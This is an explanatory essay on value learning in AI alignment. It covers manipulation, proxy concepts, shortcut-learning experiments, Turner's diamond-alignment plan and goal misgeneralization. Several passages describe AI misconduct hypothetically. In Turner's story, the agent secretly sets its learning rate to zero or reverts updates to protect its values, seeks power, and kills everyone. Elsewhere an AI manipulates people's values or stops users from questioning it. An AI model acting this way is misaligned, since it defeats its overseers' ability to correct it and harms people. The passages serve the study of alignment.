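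Byrnes considers several ways to define manipulation without relying on the idea of free will. Max Harms, who works on corrigibility, had suggested in 2024 that an AI should leave a person's values as they would have been if it had done nothing. Byrnes objected that even true information changes what people want. Harms replied that the rule concerns only what people want for its own sake. Learning that a shop is closed changes someone's plans but not their values, whereas hearing an AI tell intense stories about the suffering of pigs may change how much they care about pigs. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated his objection, but he doesn't know how to give an AI such an abstract goal.

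Another idea is for the AI to provide information and have no preference about what people conclude. Byrnes rejects this because he thinks nobody can explain a difficult new idea well without caring whether the listener understands it. A commenter suggested a compromise in which the AI tries to make people fully understand the evidence and arguments but doesn't try to influence their final conclusion. This would rule out some of the worst behaviour, but the AI would still choose which arguments to present.

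Jacob Cannell takes a more optimistic view in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), where he argues that much of what people value develops as a means to empowerment. Byrnes reads Cannell as expecting an AI to learn what empowerment means for itself and then apply the idea to people. Byrnes doubts that this would work, because people are still finding out what they want and nothing in the AI's experience corresponds to that. An AI that wants paperclips, for example, would resist changes to its goals simply because they would lead to fewer paperclips. Cannell agrees in reply that an AI trying to empower people might sometimes find manipulation the best way to increase their long-term potential. He considers this a trade-off for any approach, and compares it to the relationship between parents and children.

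### Can the concept be rescued?

Several replies to Byrnes try to define these ideas without mentioning free will. In one, A tells H falsehoods or partial truths, H predictably forms false beliefs, and H then acts on them in a way that serves A's preferences. This covers Bob's lie about the button, but it treats H's preferences as fixed, and the hardest cases for Byrnes are those where the preferences change.

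Wentworth offers an indirect argument that a natural concept of non-manipulation exists, even though nobody can define it yet. He suggests that general intelligence works by dividing problems into smaller ones and assigning them to different parts of the mind. A part could often achieve its own subgoal better by taking over the other parts, but if this happened all the time, the mind couldn't solve anything complicated. Any powerful mind must therefore have some method of stopping its parts from manipulating one another, and different minds may develop the same method.

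Byrnes doesn't think human minds divide up so neatly. In his example, someone who needs to dry a wool sweater before going out won't shrink it in a hot dryer, because they still want to look nice while they think about drying. Wentworth replied that people often lose sight of the larger goal while working on part of it. Byrnes agreed, but said that they later notice the failure and learn from it. Wentworth's argument makes it plausible that such a concept exists, but it doesn't show that the concept would carry over to people, because the parts of one mind serve a common goal and an AI and its supervisor may not.

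Another commenter would replace "manipulation" with "illegitimate change of opinion". People generally trust their future opinions because they expect to know more later, but they make exceptions for times when they will be drunk or deceived. Many people refuse heroin although they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that change in their wants as legitimate. So a person's approval afterwards isn't enough to make a change legitimate. But the commenter expects a full account of legitimacy to be as complex as human values, so an AI would still need a good concept of those values.

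In a related proposal from the Alignment Research Center, as a commenter describes it, an AI should take an action only if the person's future selves would like it on the whole, including those who would exist if the AI had acted differently. Suppose an AI could show someone an ad so persuasive that they would devote their life to making paperclips. The future self who saw it would be pleased. Most of the others could ask the AI for an honest description of that future and would be horrified, so the AI wouldn't show the ad. The method requires an honest AI and a sensible way to weigh the future selves against each other. The commenter guesses that it would fail for extremely intelligent systems that relied only on future humans.

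The more practical replies don't use an exact definition. A user could tell the AI not to do anything the user would consider manipulative, and to report doubtful cases. This works if the AI's strongest goal is to follow instructions. If it also has another goal, it might keep the user from ever asking whether its actions are manipulative.

Byrnes's argument is therefore compatible with one kind of shared concept of manipulation. An AI that has to predict people's behaviour will learn what they call manipulation, because it needs to know what will make them angry. But that concept includes all of people's inconsistencies, and it describes their present judgements, which a persuasive AI could change. An exact concept would avoid these problems, and Wentworth's argument gives some reason to think there is one, but nobody has found one.

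### Giving "human flourishing" a high value directly

In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023), Byrnes asks what would happen if designers took an AI that had learned an adequate concept of human flourishing and directly gave that concept a high value, rather than relying on reward to make the AI value it. He presents this as the least bad plan he knew for an AI whose learning algorithms resemble the brain's.

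Byrnes begins with a person who hears their greatest hero say that the moon is wonderful. If the effect is strong enough, the person comes to value the moon, and everything that involves it becomes more attractive, from trading cards to astronaut training. He roughly models the value of a thought as a weighted average of the values of its parts. The thought of a moon poster on the wall becomes more attractive because the moon is one of its parts.

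Designers would first let the AI learn about the world, including human language. They might then play it videos in which someone says "human flourishing", record which parts of its network become active, and raise the value of that activity. Byrnes points out that the activity might instead represent "a person saying the words", so they would need to study the network further to check. The concept "I am being corrigible" would be even harder to find, because designers would have to observe the AI when it was sincerely corrigible, and they couldn't tell from its behaviour when it was.

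Byrnes doesn't expect the AI to fool itself into thinking that people are flourishing. It would judge a plan for self-deception by its current values, just as someone who loves the moon wouldn't accept a paper circle on the ceiling instead. A commenter replied that people often accept such substitutes. Some bodybuilders inject oil to imitate muscle, and groups that value harmony avoid the arguments that would resolve their conflicts. Correcting such people is difficult because they judge the correction by values that already count the substitute as the real thing. This suggests that whether the AI protects flourishing or an imitation depends on how accurate its concept of flourishing was when the designers made it value that concept highly.

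A learner with an accurate concept still has to extend it to situations unlike any it learned from, which is called concept extrapolation. Byrnes describes "human flourishing" as a bundle of associations that usually go together in ordinary life. As an AI learns more and considers stranger plans, these associations stop going together, and the AI has to decide somehow which of them matter.

In an invented example, an AI rates a life by the average of four things, each scored from 0 to 1: pleasure, health, friendship, and control over one's own decisions. A good ordinary life scores 0.7 on each, for an average of 0.7. The AI finds a way to manage people's lives so completely that pleasure, health and friendship all reach 1 while control falls to 0.1. The average is now 0.775, so the AI prefers the managed life. In ordinary life, the four things rise and fall together closely enough that the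 average gives sensible answers, so the designers couldn't have learned from ordinary life that a simple average was a mistake.

In 2023, Byrnes said his plan was simply to hope for the best at this stage. He thought this might still lead to a future much better than today's world, and he had no strong reason to believe it would fail.

### Judging new cases by innate reactions or by culture

By 2025, Byrnes had become more pessimistic. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he argues that people overestimate how well the concept of "human flourishing" extends to new cases. The phrase is largely another way of saying "good". When people ask whether some strange future would count as flourishing, they imagine it from different angles and notice their innate reactions. The concept seems to extend well because they apply their entire capacity for moral judgement to each new case.

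An AI built on the 2023 plan would have learned the associations but wouldn't have the human reactions behind them. The same problem would arise if the designers chose corrigibility instead. Byrnes's example is persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up their faith, which fits some associations of corrigibility and conflicts with others. A person would think about it until they felt some way about it. The AI might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace its confused concept with new ones that have no value attached, and become indifferent to people.

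This also exposes a weakness in relying on natural abstractions. To decide whether a new technology is good, an AI has to consider the world in which people use it, and the natural concepts of that world may differ from today's. A concept that stays precise in every future the AI could create would avoid the problem, but it would also have to be safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly and useful for protecting society from other dangerous AIs. Byrnes knows of no concept that meets all three conditions.

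He anticipates the objection that language models already give sensible answers about flourishing in science-fiction scenarios. He replies that these cases aren't new to the models, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, and that truly new cases would be as unfamiliar as today's world would be to an ancient Egyptian. This is a fair reason not to take good answers about familiar fiction as proof, but it also makes his claim hard to test, since any example people have written about no longer counts as new.

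A commenter questioned the central role of innate reactions, arguing that much of morality comes from culture, which the world model can learn from outside. For most of history, the commenter noted, people lived beside slaves and felt little concern about their suffering. Almost nobody before the eighteenth century had anything like utilitarian compassion for all people. Some people now feel it strongly because they learned the ideas first and the feelings followed. The commenter added that models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus already reason about unusual cases with moral intuitions learned from human writing and later training, and would rather have the world ruled by a being with that model's morality than by a randomly chosen person.

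Byrnes replied that innate drives make people want to absorb culture, particularly from those they admire. He also argued that utilitarian compassion builds on ordinary compassion, which is why no moral movement campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves. Both sides can accept the historical examples, but they disagree about whether a machine could learn to care about people from culture alone, without drives that make it care about anything human. Byrnes conceded that he might have been thinking about the flourishing argument wrongly and said he was still considering it.

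Byrnes restated the difficulty as a dilemma in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). If designers keep correcting the AI's sense of good and bad with new labelled examples, new technology will eventually produce cases where the labels no longer match what the designers meant, which leads to specification gaming. If they stop, the AI's understanding of the world will keep changing until its old reactions no longer mean what they did. He now thinks designers should mostly keep updating, partly because human societies have always done so. He would also delay the AI's use of radically new technology, though he notes that careful philosophical thinking alone could change its concepts just as severely.

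## How one reward spreads value over the concepts active at the time

Several concepts are active when the diamond agent receives its reward, and the learning algorithm has to divide the credit among them. The simplest model of this has two equations. It replaces the weighted average from Byrnes's *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* with a weighted sum, which behaves similarly and is easier to calculate.

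### A weighted sum of concepts

Let aᵢ be the activation of concept i, meaning how strongly it figures in what the agent is perceiving or thinking. Let wᵢ be its weight, the value attached to each unit of activation. The value function's estimate is

V = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

When a reward r arrives, each weight changes by

Δwᵢ = η × (r − V) × aᵢ.

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size, and r − V is the prediction error. Inactive concepts gain nothing, and strongly active ones gain more than weakly active ones. The model doesn't include later rewards, so it suits a single event such as reaching a diamond.

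Suppose every diamond in the training room is shiny. When the agent reaches one, "diamond" has an activation of 1 and "shiny" an activation of 2, because the shine is easy to notice. The reward is 1, both weights start at 0, and the learning rate η is 0.1. The first reward raises the weight of "diamond" to 0.1 and that of "shiny" to 0.2, so the agent values the next diamond at 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.5. The second reward exceeds this value by 0.5, and that error raises the weights to 0.15 and 0.3. Each further reward halves the remaining error, and the weights settle at 0.2 and 0.4.

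The agent now predicts its reward exactly, but it values a piece of shiny glass at 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and a dull, uncut diamond at only 0.2.

The rewards alone didn't determine this outcome, because any weights for which "diamond" plus twice "shiny" equals 1 would predict them perfectly. A weight of 1 on "diamond" and 0 on "shiny" would do so, for example, and would make the agent value diamonds alone. Training produces the mixture because every update changes the two weights in proportion to the concepts' activations. "Shiny" gets twice the weight and has twice the activation, so it accounts for four times as much of the value. When two concepts always occur together, their relative activation, or salience, determines how much value each receives, and the usual result is a mixture. If the agent instead had four separate concepts related to shine, each with an activation of 1, together they would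 also account for 0.8 of the value.

If the agent also meets shiny glass that brings no reward, only weights of 1 for "diamond" and 0 for "shiny" fit everything it has seen. Training moves the weights towards these values slowly. Five rewards brought the original estimate within about 3 per cent of the reward. If the agent then meets glass and diamonds alternately, the weights are about 0.55 for "diamond" and 0.15 for "shiny" after ten of each, and about 0.93 and 0.03 after forty of each. Each piece of glass lowers the weight of "shiny", but the next diamond then brings more reward than the agent expected, which raises both weights again.

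The order in which concepts form also matters. Suppose the agent has a concept of shininess from the start and only later learns to recognise diamonds. By then "shiny" may have a weight of 0.5, which predicts the whole reward. No error remains, so "diamond" gains no value. Byrnes calls this the "finders keepers" side of credit assignment, and it resembles blocking in animal conditioning. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner relies on the same effect to favour "diamond". Once that concept predicts the reward, little error is left to give value to any stranger concepts the agent forms later.

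The table gives the values that result from each of these histories and from another in which "diamond" is the more salient concept. All four agents behave identically as long as they encounter only shiny diamonds.

| Training history | Weights ("diamond", "shiny") | Shiny diamond | Shiny glass | Dull diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shininess twice as active as diamond | 0.2, 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
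| Diamond twice as active as shininess | 0.4, 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| "Shiny" valued before "diamond" formed | 0, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unrewarded shiny glass added | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In Byrnes's *self dialogue do behaviorist rewards make scheming agis*, an imagined optimist argues that if reward and helpfulness are reasonably well correlated, helpfulness will come to seem good to the AI. This is correct in the weighted-sum model, since any concept active when an unexpected reward arrives gains some value. Turner doesn't expect an agent to value only diamonds. The one in his story also comes to value games, power and, weakly, human approval, and he asks only that it value diamonds strongly.

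The proxy becomes dangerous when the agent has options that the training room didn't contain. If a large mirror gives "shiny" an activation of 5, the agent with weights of 0.2 and 0.4 values the mirror at 2, twice as much as any diamond it was rewarded for. A capable planner would search for options it values this highly, so even a modest weight on a proxy can come to control its behaviour.

Much therefore depends on the activations, which are not determined by the object alone. Byrnes notes that the value of a thought depends on which aspects of it a person attends to. Turner's agent begins by imitating people who walk towards diamonds because they want diamonds, and he expects it to represent a nearby diamond strongly. If he is right, the second row of the table is more accurate than the first. The model takes the activations as given, so it can't be used to determine which row is more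 accurate.

### Where deep networks depart from the model

In the weighted sum, the concepts are fixed and only their weights change. Training a deep network also changes the layers that compute the concepts, so a useful concept can grow stronger or form for the first time. The layers are also nonlinear, so the effect of one concept can depend on which others are present. For example, a deep network could learn to approach shiny things except in the three places where it once found glass. It would then fit all its past rewards without valuing diamonds any more than before.

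Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which predict labels instead of rewards. Prediction errors change their weights in much the same way, although classifiers don't plan or want anything. Researchers in this field call a proxy a shortcut or spurious feature, and the intended feature the core feature.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated two properties that make a network use a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input. They generated artificial data with two hidden features. The core feature gave the right label 90 per cent of the time, and the shortcut did so less often. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying its strength, trained networks on the data, and tested them on 900 combinations of the two features.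 They compared the networks with a statistically optimal classifier, because some reliance on the shortcut is reasonable when it carries real information.

When both features were equally predictive, the networks favoured the more available one. With a large enough difference in availability, they favoured the shortcut even though it was less predictive. In one set of tests, where the shortcut was right 85 per cent of the time and 64 times as strong as the core feature, the bias towards it grew with the number of layers. Linear models, which are weighted sums, showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Hermann and colleagues also proved that a simplified two-layer network has the bias if its units are of a common nonlinear type, but not if they are linear.

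Salience heavily biased the weighted sum in the worked example but not the linear model in the experiment, because their training data differed. The two features in the experiment often disagreed, and 3,200 examples were plenty to determine the best weights for 100 inputs, so the linear model had only one good solution, however strong the shortcut was. Many solutions fit the diamond agent's training, and salience determined which one it learned. More worryingly, the experiment also showed that salience continues to matter in nonlinear networks even when the data favour the core feature.

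The same happens with pictures. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, and a standard vision network relied too much on whichever shape covered more of the image. When the larger shape was four times as available, the network relied too much on it even if its colour indicated the label less reliably. They also trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs with water or land behind the birds, and the networks relied on the background more than its reliability justified. Enlarging the bird, blanking out patches of the background or removing its colour all made the networks more accurate on birds in the wrong surroundings.

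### Does the simplest concept win?

Pessimists often expect a learner to settle on the simplest concept that fits its rewards. Many experiments support some version of this, but "simple" can refer to a feature that is linearly related to the label, one along which the data vary a lot, or one that covers many pixels. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut.

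One result suggests that what counts as simple depends on what the learner already has. In 2020, Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on images in which two features predicted the label equally well. The networks usually came to represent the feature that a linear model could more easily read from their internal activity before training.

A network that starts from raw pixels will probably learn "shiny" before "diamond", because "shiny" may require little more than detecting small bright spots, whereas telling a diamond from glass takes a lot of processing. But an agent with a rich world model has already computed both concepts, so its value function can attach value to either by changing one weight. This is Turner's reason for training the world model before giving any rewards. He thinks that "if there is a diamond, approach it" would then be a fairly direct modification of the network,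 while more contrived rules would not.

This argument seems right, and it removes one common reason to expect crude proxies, but it doesn't show that the agent will value diamonds, because a rich world model makes the proxies just as simple. If simplicity no longer distinguishes the concepts, salience and varied experience have to. The argument is also weaker for an intended concept such as human flourishing, which an agent may represent only as a loose bundle of associations, while "people are smiling" is a single concept.

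Prior training on images has not removed the problem. Hermann and colleagues found the same dependence on backgrounds in networks already trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 categories.

### Texture against shape

The best-known evidence that networks tend to rely on proxies concerns texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested convolutional networks (CNNs), then the standard design for vision. A program that redraws one picture in the style of another produced 1,280 images, each with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks sorted the images into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, chose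 it 22.1 per cent of the time, and three other networks ranged from 17 to 43 per cent.

The training images partly explain this. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects. It still had the right category among its five best guesses for 70 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures. The training task had not required the networks to use overall shape. The researchers then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81 per cent of the time.

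Much of the effect disappeared when ordinary pictures returned to the training set. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) later reported that a network trained on both kinds of picture chose the shape 34.7 per cent of the time. A network that finished its training on ordinary pictures did so only 20.5 per cent of the time, slightly less than one never trained on the repainted pictures.

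These findings became the standard account of how networks see, but later work has shown that the test exaggerates the difference. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the conflicting texture filled the background as well as the object, which gave it an advantage over the shape. People answered by clicking on small icons that resembled silhouettes, which may have pushed them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing the texture from the background raised the shape scores of ordinary networks by as much as training on repainted pictures had.

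Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further problems. Many of the images are hard for anyone to recognise. When networks could choose from all the labels they had learned, they identified the shape in 4 per cent of the images and the texture in 21 per cent, so most of their answers matched neither. The shape-bias score is also a ratio, so a network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures scores the same as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that training modelled on the development of human sight produces shape-based vision, but it measures shape bias with this same ratio.

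Burgert and colleagues weakened one kind of information at a time, instead of putting cues in conflict, and measured how much of its normal accuracy a network kept. A network may favour one cue over another only because that cue is more salient, but a large loss of accuracy when a cue is weakened shows that the network relies on it. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when they blurred the texture but preserved edges. It kept 28 per cent when they cut the picture into a grid of 36 pieces and shuffled them, which destroys local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. People kept 76 per cent on the shuffled pictures.

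The old network did rely on different information from people, but mainly on small shapes instead of texture. Its design did not make this inevitable. The same architecture with a modern training procedure kept 62 per cent of its accuracy on the shuffled pictures, and a version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, kept 76 per cent, the same as people. Some modern training procedures alter pictures in ways that resemble the test, which could account for part of the improvement. What a network relies on also depends on the subject of its training images. Networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture, which often distinguishes a field from a housing estate.

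These experiments support pessimism about the diamond agent less strongly than the original result seemed to. They still support the view that a learner uses whatever its training makes useful and easy to extract. What people consider the natural feature had little influence on the older networks, and the model that came closest to people had learned from people's descriptions of images.

### When a network has the intended feature but gives it little weight

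A network that classifies birds by their background might never have learned what distinguishes the birds, or it might have learned this but given it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested which was true, using photographs of birds pasted onto land or water. Only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a bird in the wrong surroundings. The network's accuracy was 73.8 per cent on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. When they put the same birds on a plain grey background, its worst result rose to 93.7 per cent.

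They then trained a network on pictures in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst result fell to 38.4 per cent, but it reached 94 per cent on the grey background. So it had learned to distinguish the birds, even though the background alone was enough to classify every training picture. Both networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which probably supplied much of what they needed to recognise birds.

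The last layer of such a network is a weighted sum of the features computed by the earlier layers, so the model at the beginning of this section applies to it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's output for a whole picture was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird and the background. They then replaced the last layer with one trained on a small set of pictures in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent, because the background was a useful clue in most of the pictures.

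This is the closest parallel in these experiments to an agent that has a good concept of diamonds but mostly values shininess. It gives optimists reason to think such an error can be corrected with little retraining, because the earlier layers can stay as they are. It also shows that a learner can have the intended concept and still act mainly on a proxy.

Networks do not always learn the intended feature well enough for a new last layer to recover it. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained smaller networks, without prior training, on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a more complex picture. If the digit always matched the label, the networks ignored the picture completely. When the pictures were handwritten 7s and 9s, or coats and dresses, a new last layer could still classify them with high accuracy. When they were photographs of cars and trucks, it could do so reliably only if the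 digit sometimes failed to match the label during training. Reliance on texture was also harder to correct than reliance on backgrounds. Training a new last layer on the repainted pictures raised the shape score of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 21.4 to 34 per cent, while training the whole network on them gave 81 per cent.

Some researchers reported that a new last layer helped even when its training pictures were as unbalanced as the original ones, which would have been very good news for alignment by default. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) later found no improvement when the balance was truly the same. The benefit came mainly from a larger share of the unusual combinations, sometimes because the method gave them extra weight without anyone labelling them. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious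 Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examined medical images and concluded that a network with a new last layer can do better on its worst group and still be susceptible to spurious correlations.

Choosing balanced pictures requires someone to know what the proxy is. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, tried to avoid this requirement by removing the advantage that salient features have. They showed that a linear classifier trained in the usual way on a network's features favours the directions in which those features vary most. Whitening rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. In one artificial test, the spurious feature was five times as strong as the core feature and agreed with the label in 90 per cent of the training examples. The ordinary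 classifier relied on the spurious feature and used irrelevant noise to fit the exceptions. After whitening, the classifier was almost perfectly accurate on new data, provided there were fewer noise features than training examples.

Whitening depends on those exceptions. In the diamond agent's first training room, every diamond was shiny, so "diamond" and "shiny" varied together along a single direction. Whitening would rescale that direction without separating the two concepts, and the ratio of their weights would stay 1 to 2.

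## Whether varied experience removes the wrong concepts

Training can separate "diamond" from "shiny" only if the agent encounters cases where the two differ, such as shiny glass that earns no reward or a dull diamond that does. Optimists expect long and varied training to include enough of these cases, even for proxies that nobody thought of, while pessimists expect some proxies to survive and to do the most damage once the agent is capable.

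### Values built over many contexts

Shard theory contains the most detailed version of the optimists' argument. In this theory, a reward strengthens whatever influenced the agent's decision in that situation, so a new shard is narrow. A shard that formed while the agent walked up to a diamond on a table may have no effect during a game of chess. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner therefore puts a diamond at the end of many tasks, including chess games and mazes. The concept "diamond" is then active for every reward, while chess concepts are active only for rewards that follow chess. He expects the diamond shard to be strengthened the most and to become active in most situations.

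The weighted-sum model supports this. Suppose an agent practises k tasks equally often and all weights start at 0. Each reward is 1, and the two concepts with an activation of 1 when it arrives are "diamond", which is present in every task, and one specific to the task, such as "checkmate". The weight of "diamond" then settles at k/(k + 1), and the weight of each task-specific concept at 1/(k + 1). With one task, both weights are 0.5. The weight of "diamond" rises to about 0.91 with ten tasks and about 0.99 with a hundred.

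But if the diamonds are always shiny, "shiny" is active at every reward too, just as strongly as "diamond". It therefore ends up with the same weight, k/(2k + 1), which is 0.48 for ten tasks and just under 0.5 for a hundred. Adding more kinds of task removes the concepts that differ between tasks, but not the ones that always accompany a diamond, so the trainers have to vary the stones to remove "shiny".

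### Turner's training plan

Turner presents his plan as a story with many invented details, to see whether anything clearly prevents simple methods from working. He wants an agent that makes a lot of diamonds, not one that makes as many as possible. The exercise is only about getting an intended value into an agent, so he counts it as a success even though the AI in the story kills everyone.

The agent first learns, without rewards, to predict a large collection of images, text and other data, and then to move by imitating people in simulations. Both datasets contain more diamonds than usual. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, the agent's world model should contain a concept of diamond much like ours.

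The trainers next reward the agent for approaching diamonds. They also replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs, a small object or a white shiny object, and penalise the agent for approaching these. They could also look inside the network to see which features a diamond activates, and build scenes that only the diamond feature sorts correctly. Turner wants these steps to come before the agent knows anything about its training, because an agent that understood the process could avoid sapphires merely to stop training from removing its liking for them. He isn't worried about occasional mistaken rewards, since one given near a wall will only slightly strengthen some habit to do with walls.

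The tasks then become harder, and the trainers add gambles. For example, they reward the agent for choosing a 50 per cent chance of five diamonds and penalise it for choosing two diamonds for certain, which should make it want more diamonds instead of settling for a few. The world model keeps growing and could form strange new concepts that predict the reward as well as "diamond" does. Turner expects the established diamond concept to block them, an effect known as gradient starvation.

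Eventually the agent understands its own training. It can foresee that some updates would make it care less about diamonds and so lead to fewer of them, and it avoids those updates. Turner suggests that it could try out updates on copies of itself, return to an earlier version after a bad one, or secretly set its learning rate to zero. The agent also settles conflicts between its shards. If looking at a nearby diamond would mean losing a hundred distant ones, it can fetch the hundred first and look at the nearby one later. The agent therefore has reason to merge its shards into one consistent set of preferences. Diamonds dominate that set in the story because the diamond shards were the strongest.

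In this last stage, the agent protects whatever it values when it becomes capable enough to do so, whether or not its trainers intended it. If "shiny" still has a large weight at that point, the agent will protect its liking for shiny things just as carefully, and more varied experience won't remove it. So the plan depends on the early checks. Turner also leaves some later difficulties open. For instance, an agent that believes it is a robot may discover that it runs on a server farm, and it isn't clear what being near a diamond would then mean to it.

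### Soares's objections and Turner's replies

Soares doubts that the plan would produce a capable agent that cares mainly about diamonds. He argues that training that is only about diamonds would produce a simple robot that steers towards them. If the trainers add tasks that require thought, he expects the rewards to also promote goals such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner replies that his tasks do require thought, and agrees that the agent will develop other values. In his story, the agent comes to want power for its own sake because power is useful in so many tasks.

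Soares has the better of this exchange, in my reading of the model above, only if such goals are common to all the tasks.

Understanding the world helps an agent with chess, mazes and walking, so it accompanies reward as constantly as shininess does. Adding more tasks like these won't stop the agent from valuing it, but adding tasks in which the agent thinks well and still gets no diamond might.

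Soares also expects the diamond value itself to form incorrectly. He thinks the agent would acquire many subgoals about glittering things, stones cut in certain styles, and being close to diamonds rather than there being diamonds. Turner asks why Soares writes "rather than" instead of "in addition to", since an agent that values diamonds and also likes glitter would still make diamonds. He agrees that the diamond shard may not form properly, and considers this one of the most likely ways for his plan to fail, but he thinks fairly simple measures could prevent it.

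Whether an agent that values glitter in addition to diamonds would still make diamonds depends on how the two values combine. Suppose the agent gives 1 point for each diamond and 0.3 points for each unit of glitter. A diamond has one unit of glitter, and the material for it could instead make ten mirrors with one unit each. The diamond is worth 1.3 points and the ten mirrors 3, so the agent makes only mirrors. But if each value grows with the logarithm of the amount, so that each further diamond or mirror matters less, the agent does best by using about 85 per cent of the material for diamonds. Valuing glitter in addition to diamonds is therefore compatible with Turner's purposes if the agent's values have diminishing returns or its shards bargain with one another, but may not be if the agent adds up points. Soares predicts that the best outcome by the agent's mixed values would contain something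 other than diamonds. Turner replies that a strong diamond shard would reject any plan for such an outcome.

Soares and Turner's remaining disagreement is about reflection. Soares points out that most people couldn't kill a hundred thousand people one after another, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant people, or less about nearby ones. The stronger feeling also doesn't always prevail. A person may greatly enjoy mocking their opponents, feel slightly uneasy about it, and decide on reflection that the unease matters more. Turner answers that a value's strength is still some evidence that it will last, and that a value is most at risk when it directly opposes other powerful ones. Making diamonds and making staples compete only for materials, so an agent with shards for both could divide its resources between them.

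One participant in the discussion expected that the shards most closely tied to planning would decide the outcome. They compared weaker shards to their own urge to eat ice cream whenever they see it, which they don't regard as an important value. Another participant suggested treating reflection as one more context, and rewarding the agent when it reflects and concludes in favour of diamonds. But an agent that can reflect like this may also know that it is in training, in which case the trainers can't simply trust its conclusions.

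### How many contexts are enough?

A short calculation shows why variety might be so effective. Suppose there are 1,000 proxies, and each has a 0.1 probability of being exposed in any given context, meaning that it predicts a different reward there than the intended concept does. If the contexts are independent and one exposure removes a proxy, the expected number of proxies left after n contexts is 1,000 × 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.03 after 100 contexts. With twice as many proxies, it would take only about seven more contexts to reach the same number.

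The number of surviving proxies depends heavily on the assumptions. If the 100 contexts are really ten groups of near-copies, they count as ten, and about 349 proxies survive. If ten of the 1,000 proxies have only a 0.001 chance of exposure in each context, about nine of them survive all 100. A proxy that no context exposes, such as "whatever sets off the reward sensor", survives indefinitely. Other proxies remain hidden because the agent doesn't yet have the options that would expose them. For example, an agent that can't make new materials will never encounter one that its concept of diamond wrongly includes.

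The agent's own behaviour also affects which contexts it meets. If it already goes only to shiny stones, it may never find out that a dull one would have brought a reward.

The calculation also assumes one exposure is enough, but each reward changes the weights only a little. Finding out how much exposure a real network needs would take experiments.

### Games in which agents learned the proxy

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. One used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The agents trained on 100,000 levels that varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

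When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023), a later rerun, found that such an agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A program that chose at random among three ways of moving right happened to run into it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

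Langosco and colleagues also found that the agent's value function gave much higher estimates at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that whether a coin was visible made no noticeable difference. When they made the end wall passable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, although the value function's estimate was highest just before the wall. So the value function had learned to favour the wall, while the part of the network that chose actions had learned to move right. Even a value function that favoured the coin might not have been enough to make this agent seek it.

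The agents sought the coin far more reliably when its position was random in just 2 per cent of training levels, and more randomness helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to also find coins in the other four-fifths, where it had never seen one.

The same remedy worked less well in a maze, where a mouse looked for cheese that had always been in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agents improved, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Placing the cheese a few squares from the corner shows that the exact corner is the wrong goal, but an agent can still succeed by heading for that part of the maze.

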